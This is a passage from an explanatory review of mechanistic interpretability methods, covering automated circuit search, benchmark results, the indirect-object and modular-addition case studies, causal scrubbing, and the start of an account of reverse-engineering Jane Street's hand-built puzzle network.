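Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear parts of the network after the patched component. They correct it with the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then

effect ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

A program can compute the second term without building H, using about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Dividing the size of the second term by that of the first gives a score that flags doubtful components, so researchers can correct only those. In the capped example, a single correction would not help, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at x = 2. Splitting the change into several steps works better, because later steps reach the sloping part of the curve. With five steps, the method reduced errors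 by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the version of integrated gradients that Zhang and Wang use as a comparison takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

### Training a switch for every edge

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z × (normal value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value)

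A z of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, and a z of 0 patches it completely. Because z can take any value in between, gradient descent can search for a good setting, as *SafeSeek* (2026) explains. The training program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the z's, using an objective that rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises keeping many edges. At the end, it rounds each z to 0 or 1.

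This method adjusts all the edges together, whereas attribution patching scores each edge as if the others were unchanged. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two, on the grounds that attribution patching is fast but can miss important interactions between components.

A flexible search can also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues tested this by shuffling a network's weights so that it no longer performed the task, then searching it for circuits that imitated the original network. An earlier method, which trains switches for whole components, had some success at finding them, especially when it replaced the outputs of switched-off components with zeros. When such a search finds a circuit that matches a network's behaviour, the match may therefore be partly a product of the optimisation.

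### Current standings

The main comparison of these methods is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. One score is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over all sizes, so lower is better. The other is higher when circuits perform the task well.

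*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from three more teams. The table shows the average gap for some of the methods.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
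| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Trained switches | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | not run |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not run |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small, even though it measures what the other methods estimate. The researchers suggest this was because exact patching needs so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effects of patching edges separately may not predict the effect of patching many together.

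The best 2025 entries refined EAP-IG. One team noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so it repeatedly resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This gave some of the lowest gaps, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Another team averaged the scores from edge pruning and three kinds of attribution patching. Its circuits performed the task best in most of its tests, which covered only the two smallest models.

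*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) still called EAP-IG the state of the art among patching-based methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts several kinds of search in one library, so users can check whether different searches find the same circuit.

Very small circuits have little effect on the benchmark's score, because it averages over the whole range of sizes. Circuits with at least 20% of the edges account for 80% of that range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% of the edges but worked perfectly from 2% upwards would have an average gap of about 0.014, better than most entries in the table. But 1% of GPT-2 Small's graph is more than 300 edges, which is about as many as anyone could hope to read.

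### Searching over features

A head or an MLP may do several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these roles. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something people recognise, such as plural nouns. In 2024 Marks and colleagues published sparse feature circuits, a method that applies attribution patching with integrated gradients to these features. Hanna and colleagues note that this version blends the activations inside the model instead of the prompts, so it needs more compute as the model gets deeper.

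Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, explain a model's response to a single prompt. The method builds a substitute model by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output using sparse features. It also freezes the attention weights at their values on that prompt, which makes one feature's direct effect on another linear, so the method can calculate it exactly within the substitute model. Extra nodes represent the part of the output that the features don't reproduce. The method then removes weak connections, and a researcher groups related features. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to features for Austin.

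Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate rests on their own judgement, not on a measurement against known mechanisms. Freezing attention also leaves out of the graph the part of the computation that makes a head attend to one word instead of another.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether sparse features match the variables in the algorithm people would expect a model to use. A model adding 17 and 25, for example, should have a variable for carrying the one. If a researcher has found that variable, patching in its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, such patches produced the predicted answer 38% of the time with sparse features and 47% with the ordinary dimensions of the activations. A method trained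 to find the variable reached 54%. Sparse features did not make a known variable easier to locate in these tests, though they may still be easier for people to read.

### Results that change with the settings

Conmy and colleagues repeated their ACDC experiments with different metrics and patches. The scores in the table measure how well ACDC recovered known circuits as the threshold varied. A score of 1 is perfect, and random choices would score about 0.5.

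| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Name completion | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Compiled program: proportions | not used | 0.68 | not used | 1.00 |
| Compiled program: reversing a list | not used | 0.20 | not used | 1.00 |

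The compiled programs are small transformers whose weights come from Tracr, a tool that translates a program into a network, so their correct circuits are known. ACDC found both circuits perfectly when patching with zeros but did much worse with corrupted prompts. On the language tasks, zeros usually made the results worse. The run that kept 68 edges on the greater-than task used the task's own metric. With that metric, ACDC scored only 0.46 across thresholds, so the run's lack of false discoveries is not typical of that setting.

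Whether ACDC finds a component can depend on the threshold and the metric. Some heads in the name-completion circuit work against the right answer. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found these heads only when the threshold was so low that the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that the earlier hand analysis had not identified. It never found the opposing heads when the metric was the gap between the two names.

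In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers patch a model can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the patch partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, so the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, rather than produce the right name.

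Researchers can also mean different things by "keeping the circuit" when they test its faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the test. One kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. The other followed a common practice and kept every edge leaving any component with at least one selected edge. The second version raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it also kept many edges that the search had rejected. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report the patch, the metric and the exact edges they kept.

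### Backup components

When two components can each do the same job, patching either one alone may have no effect. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes "x or y":

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

If x and y are both 1, the output is 1. Patching either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. Exact patching of single edges therefore gives both a score of zero. Attribution patching does too, because the function is flat at that point. ACDC deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other, because deleting both would change the output. The earlier switch-training method also kept only one, since keeping both would increase the penalty on size.

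Integrated gradients can handle this case if it lowers both inputs together. As they fall from 1 to 0, the slope for each input is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so each gets an estimated effect of −0.5. These add up to the true joint effect of −1. This may be one reason EAP-IG can produce better circuits than exact patching.

Backup components in language models can be harder to detect. Researchers who analysed the name-completion circuit by hand found attention heads that become active mainly when other heads stop working. Blending two prompts doesn't necessarily trigger these backup heads, because the main heads are still working.

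### Circuits for one kind of prompt

A search can only find parts that affect the model's behaviour on the prompts used. Conmy and colleagues ran their name-completion search on 50 sentences from a single template, so the result could depend on where the names appear or on the verb. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work showing that even the circuit researchers found by hand for this task can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

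One response is to run a separate search for each kind of prompt, but different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a simple copying task while varying how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were less specialised for rare or common words than they looked. Edges unique to one frequency group usually helped with the others too, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search within the same group also produced different edges.

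As a check, they trained small transformers to use one rule after one cue and a different rule after another cue. The same tests correctly detected two mechanisms. Trying each circuit on the other's prompts can therefore show whether a model uses one mechanism or two. When Rai and colleagues ran tests of this kind, at least one circuit in most pairs failed on the other's prompts.

### Circuits too large to read

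Making a circuit small enough to understand can stop it from doing the task. In the Python documentation experiment, the full model scored the right variable name higher than the wrong ones by 0.48 on average. A 34-edge circuit from ACDC closely resembled the one researchers had found by hand, but its average difference was −1.7, so it scored wrong names higher. The hand-found circuit, with 37 edges, had a difference of −1.6. With a lower threshold, ACDC produced a circuit with a difference of 0.58, but it had 258 edges.

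Hanna and colleagues encountered the same problem on a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. They had aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, but a fully faithful circuit needed 2,000 edges, about 6% of the graph. They also warned that this circuit might have reached its score by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. Automated search saves researchers the work of testing thousands of edges, but understanding the 2,000 that remain still takes a lot of work.

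### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the natural solution, finding the smallest circuit that works, is hard for ordinary layered networks. Given a network, one input and a number u, finding at most u neurons that by themselves produce the network's output on that input is NP-complete, like verification of ReLU networks. The problem stays hard when the network has only a few layers, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

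Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. A program can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but just checking it on all inputs is a difficult verification problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to certify circuits over a set of inputs, but most searches test only a sample.

An easier problem is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot work without. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit works and needs that last neuron, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the harder one.

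Deleting edges one at a time can leave extra parts in the circuit when two edges cancel each other. Suppose one edge adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Deleting either one alone changes the output by 3, so ACDC keeps both, although deleting both would change nothing. The smallest circuit omits them, but a researcher may still want to know that they exist, so size is only one measure of a good explanation.

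Early deletions can also force a search to keep parts it would not otherwise need. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that produce mathematical formulas and found that a search of this kind returned larger circuits than a competing method. Two of the search's circuits also failed on new examples, while none of the competing method's did. Testing the final circuit more thoroughly doesn't fully solve the problem. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed circuits that passed formal tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality but contained smaller circuits that also passed.

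These worst-case hardness results rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, unless P = NP, but a trained network may be much easier than the ones in the proofs. Verification is also NP-complete, yet solvers now settle the aircraft networks' properties within two minutes. Since the one-input problem is in the same class, researchers could translate it into a logic formula and give it to a SAT solver. Some of the proofs use networks with yes-or-no outputs and require an exact match, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that comes close. Whether that tolerance makes the problem easier is an open question.

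Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are so convenient, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is weak, since crude algorithms could return such circuits even when the problem is easy. But it also gives no reason to assume that a search has found the smallest circuit, so anyone who claims this needs to prove it separately.

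## Forming and testing hypotheses by hand

A circuit search returns a list of edges, and somebody still has to work out what they compute. Researchers usually do this by repeating five steps:

1. Notice a regularity in the network's outputs, weights or activations.
2. Propose an algorithm that would produce it.
3. Find a prediction that follows from this algorithm but not from a rival one.
4. Intervene on the network to check the prediction.
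5. Revise the algorithm if the prediction fails, and start again.

The third step is the easiest to neglect. For the absolute-difference network, for example, every pair in which *a* is larger also fits the description "it subtracts *b* from *a*". The pair (2, 5) rules out that description, because subtraction would give −3 and the network gives 3.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 Small picks the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores.

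A simple algorithm would produce this behaviour: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. It was harder to find out whether GPT-2 Small does this, and which of its 144 attention heads are involved.

Ordinary patching can't fully answer that, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which measures one head's direct effect on a chosen receiver:

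1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the head's output taken from the copy. Hold all other attention heads at their original values, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute normally.
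4. Measure how much the gap between the two names has changed.

The receiver can be the model's output or part of another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned the technique into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on it. Three of these put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and the researchers guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. If so, they should copy other names too. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

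The next receiver was the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four earlier heads had a large effect on them, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they could be passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers built sentences that changed one and kept the other. Both signals had an effect, but the effect of position was larger.

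They then patched the heads that feed these four. Activations from sentences with altered positions lowered the gap at least 88% as much as patching the four heads themselves did, while activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is strong evidence that the earlier heads send a kind of pointer to the first "John". A search algorithm's list of edges would not have revealed what these heads send.

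| Group of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto "went" |
| Induction | Second "John" | Use that copy to find "went", and so also signal where "John" appeared |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
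| Name mover | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Take over when the name movers stop working |

The circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

### Two surprises during the analysis

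Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads after switching off all three name movers. They expected this to ruin the model's performance, but the gap fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model then revealed new heads that affected the output directly. The researchers added eight of them to the circuit, although only four closely resembled the original name movers.

They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found that such compensation is imperfect and noisy, and that possibly 30% of it comes from layer normalisation rescaling the remaining signals.

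The other surprise came from a mistake in the experiments. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes an early version that switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over name-completion sentences. Doing this to the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. But all those sentences repeat a name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated. The team switched to averages over sentences with three different names. Someone who trusted the first result would have discarded two correct parts of the explanation.

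### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Here M is the model, C is the circuit, and F is the average gap between the two names when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when a researcher removes the same parts from both. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

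|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, and either can do the job alone. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. If K is that mechanism, however, the circuit fails while the model carries on, which exposes the omission.

There are too many possible sets K to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A third method built K one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap, so the circuit failed the hardest version of its creators' own test.

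**Minimality** requires every part of the circuit to matter. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that, once K is removed, also removing v substantially changes the circuit's performance. Every part passed, but the smallest effect was only about 1% of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's gap, closer than the full circuit's 0.46, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would wrongly have seemed the better explanation, because dropping heads that work against the right answer can raise a circuit's performance and compensate for other omissions.

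### What the explanation predicts

If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two names and the part where John gives something. The model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control that repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. One author found these examples after about an hour's thought, though the team accepted that people could have found them without knowing the circuit.

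The same experiment also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names appear twice, discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output, yet the model still ranks the right name higher about three times in four, so something else must determine its output in these cases. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t* makes this objection.

Averages can also hide failures on ordinary sentences. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that one family of templates allows and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy in its own run of the task. The 99.3% figure is higher partly because it is based on comparing the scores of only two names. An explanation of the average gap may not explain these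 failures.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these pairs right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

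The first clue came when Tom Lieberum, one of the authors, noticed that activations inside the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, showed that the network's representation of its inputs significantly used only six of 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six. A network that had only memorised the answers should have spread its activity across many frequencies.

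These waves suggested that the network places the numbers on a circle. For a modulus p and a frequency k, the number *n* sits at the angle 2πk*n*/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the same point, just as subtracting p from a number leaves its remainder mod p unchanged.

With p = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°, so their angles add up to 411.4°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4°, the position of 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

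The network can do this by multiplying waves instead of adding angles. If w = 2πk/p, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute approximate versions of these two values. For each possible answer *c*, the final layer then combines them:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

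For each *c*, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store in its weights, so this step is a weighted sum.

The result is largest for the correct answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle is 2πk(a + b − c)/p, so k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, then k shares no factor with p other than 1, so a + b − c must be a multiple of p. Exactly one *c* from 0 to p − 1 satisfies this, and it is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

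Here are the scores for a = 3, b = 5 and p = 7:

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

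One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding more widens the margin, because wrong answers that score well on one frequency score badly on another. This matters much more for p = 113, where a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998.

### Testing the waves

The weights closely matched the proposal. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the map from neurons to outputs with less than 0.55% error. A sum of the five predicted waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

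Nanda and colleagues also intervened to test whether the close match was a by-product of some other mechanism. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs significantly increased the network's loss (its measure of error), while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the waves were incidental.

The researchers also tested the neurons by replacing 433 of the 512 with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which increased the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

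The explanation also helped to show why accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly, which people had asked before anyone knew the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues tracked the waves during training and found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

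*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the Fourier features as established and studies how training produces them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to a different mechanism.

### Causal scrubbing

Both teams designed their own tests, which makes it hard to compare their explanations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation behind the name-completion study, proposed a standard procedure. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph, in which each node is a quantity such as "the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*", and matches these nodes to parts of the network. A program then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right:

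1. Pick an input from the dataset.
2. For each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use its activation on a random input.
3. For each part that the hypothesis treats as relevant, use an input on which the matching quantity has the same value.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds into that part, back to the start of the network.
5. Repeat for many inputs and compare the performance with the original network's.

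Consider again h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a) and y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ measures how far *a* exceeds *b* and that h₂ is irrelevant. On the input (5, 2), the program may take h₁ from (9, 6), where it is also 3, and h₂ from any input. If it takes h₂ from (2, 5), where h₂ is 3, the output becomes 6 instead of 3, so the hypothesis fails. If the hypothesis is instead that h₁ measures how far *a* exceeds *b* and h₂ measures how far *b* exceeds *a*, the program can take h₂ only from inputs where *b* does not exceed *a*, such as (8, 1), and the output stays at 3.

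Redwood's researchers applied the method to induction heads, which complete repeated text. If a passage mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "ley".

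*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this explanation on a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Performance was scored on a scale from 0%, when the induction heads ran on unrelated text, to 100% for the intact model. Tested separately, the part about what the heads copy recovered 90% of the performance, the part about how "ley" gets its mark recovered 79%, and the part about what the heads look for recovered 51%. All three tested together recovered only 35%.

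The researchers revised the hypothesis several times. Including the average influence of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%. Letting the induction heads match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%, and a better account of three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token raised it to 86%. Another version reached 91%, but it left some heads unrestricted and so explained less. A vague hypothesis can more easily get a high score because it allows fewer replacements.

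The name-completion circuit also did worse under causal scrubbing. Alexandre Variengien, one of its discoverers, found that the gap between names fell to 50% of the original, and to 22% when the hypothesis specified more of the paths, compared with 87% in the earlier faithfulness test. He attributed the difference partly to causal scrubbing's use of random activations instead of averages, and partly to its restriction of individual paths. The results varied enormously between sentences, but he concluded that many paths outside the circuit matter and have no short description.

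### How much a score can establish

A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't detect that a researcher has confused them. Redwood Research also warns that a hypothesis can score too well by leaving out parts of the network that work against the behaviour, as with the negative name movers. It proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

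Low scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is basically wrong or that it is mostly right but misses minor factors, and Redwood's researchers had no settled way to tell which. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, later wrote that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. But a commenter who applied causal scrubbing to the modular-addition hypothesis reported that the hypothesis held up well, so the method can apparently support a precise explanation when the network has one.

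### Time, tasks and tests

Explaining one behaviour by hand realistically takes person-months. Wang and colleagues, a team of five, did not have time for some checks of the duplicate token and induction heads. They also left the MLPs almost entirely unexplained, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were switched off. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of a one-layer network took "significant amounts of manual effort".

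Explanations of larger models have been less complete. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) describes a study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers found 45 attention heads that accounted for 80% of the scores for the answer letters and sorted them into four groups. Some heads attended to the correct letter, which explains how the model outputs its choice but not how it works out which answer is correct. Researchers can still do this kind of work on large models, but it is harder to trace a behaviour all the way back to its inputs.

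The choice of tasks also biases the record of results. The name-completion team called its approach "streetlight interpretability" because it had chosen a clean, algorithmic task that it expected to be able to explain. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that its small model and clean task made interpretability unusually easy. Success on such tasks shows that the method can work, but is a poor guide to how often it would work on behaviours chosen for their importance.

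Researchers can misinterpret a network even when its task is simple. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reverse-engineered networks that combine permutations, and it describes being confident about the conclusions as "incredibly difficult".

Researchers who test their own explanations may also stop too soon. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after removing random parts and whole groups, their circuit would have looked complete. Independent tests can reveal problems the original authors missed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to published circuits and found that removing 20% of the edges from two of them made little difference.

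### The human bottleneck

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that the main obstacle is coming up with hypotheses. He compared this task to program synthesis, the problem of writing a program that matches a given behaviour, which is hard to automate. In his account, interpretability researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing toy problems with solutions that people could easily guess. But engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down, so success on toy problems may not carry over. He concluded that mechanistic interpretability for AI safety should concentrate on generating hypotheses automatically.

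The name-completion study fits this argument well, since anyone can think of "output the name that appears once". Modular addition is a weaker fit because Nanda and colleagues found the network's algorithm by looking at its internals, although few people would have guessed that it uses trigonometry for a task that is trivial for a person. So people can sometimes recognise a mechanism they would not have invented. But Nanda and colleagues still needed to know the relevant trigonometric identities, and researchers can't count on having such knowledge when a behaviour has no textbook solution.

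Testing doesn't remove the bottleneck, because researchers can only test hypotheses that someone has proposed. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* makes this point about a related family of methods. If researchers test the wrong hypotheses, they may miss the structure that is there.

One reply to Casper was that full automation is too strict a requirement, because human judgement is so useful. People and algorithms could work together, provided that the human labour grows much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 565 times the size of GPT-2 Small. If explaining GPT-2 Small took six person-months, explaining the larger model would take about 280 person-years if labour grew in proportion to size, but only about eight person-months if it grew logarithmically.

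This reply sets a target without showing how to reach it. Circuit searches already do much of the patching, so the remaining human work is mostly proposing mechanisms and choosing tests, which are the hardest parts to automate. Another response was that full automation would still be better because it would let researchers try ideas much faster. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a system that would turn questions about a model into testable hypotheses and check them. Language-model agents have begun to repeat analyses like these. However, a famous circuit is a weak test of their ability, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the name-completion circuit from memory.

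## One network attacked by solver, tracing and guesswork

The trading firm Jane Street built a neural network by hand, published every weight and asked readers to work out what it did. The network outputs 0 for the example input, "vegetable dog", and for almost every other input. The puzzle page's only advice was to start with the last two layers. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent solution, reports that the network has 2,721 layers of weighted sums and accepts up to 55 characters of input.

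Jane Street wanted people to reason about the mechanism, so it built the network out of logic gates. Gradient methods can often find an input that raises a trained network's output, but this network has no useful gradient. The firm wasn't sure that anyone could solve the puzzle. It later published an account of how a university student named Alex solved it after his roommate had given up.

### An equality test in the last two layers

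Alex saw that the weights were whole numbers, which training almost never produces, so somebody must have written them. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. Each group receives the same 16 values, and the biases change by one from one group to the next.

Take one of those values, v, and the number x stored in the biases. The last layer combines the three neurons for v with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

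E = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

Both v and x are integers, so there are three cases:

- If v is less than x, then v − x is at most −1. All three ReLUs output 0, and E = 0.
- If v equals x, the ReLUs receive −1, 0 and 1, so E = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.
- If v is greater than x, none of the ReLUs receives a negative number, so they change nothing. E = (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1) = 0.

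E is therefore 1 when the two integers are equal and 0 otherwise. It would not always be 0 or 1 for fractions, since v = x + ½ gives E = ½.

The last layer sums 16 of these tests and a bias of −15. With k matches, the result is k − 15, which is 1 when all 16 values match, 0 when 15 match and negative otherwise. The independent solution reports a raw result of −15 for "vegetable dog", so none of the 16 values matched. A final ReLU would turn that into the 0 in the puzzle.

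Each value is a byte, a number from 0 to 255. Alex could read the 16 target bytes directly from the biases, so he knew what the rest of the network had to produce, but not how it produced those bytes from text.

### Tracing and solving

He first tried to trace the computation, and spent hours looking at graphs of sub-networks for a part he could understand. He found none.

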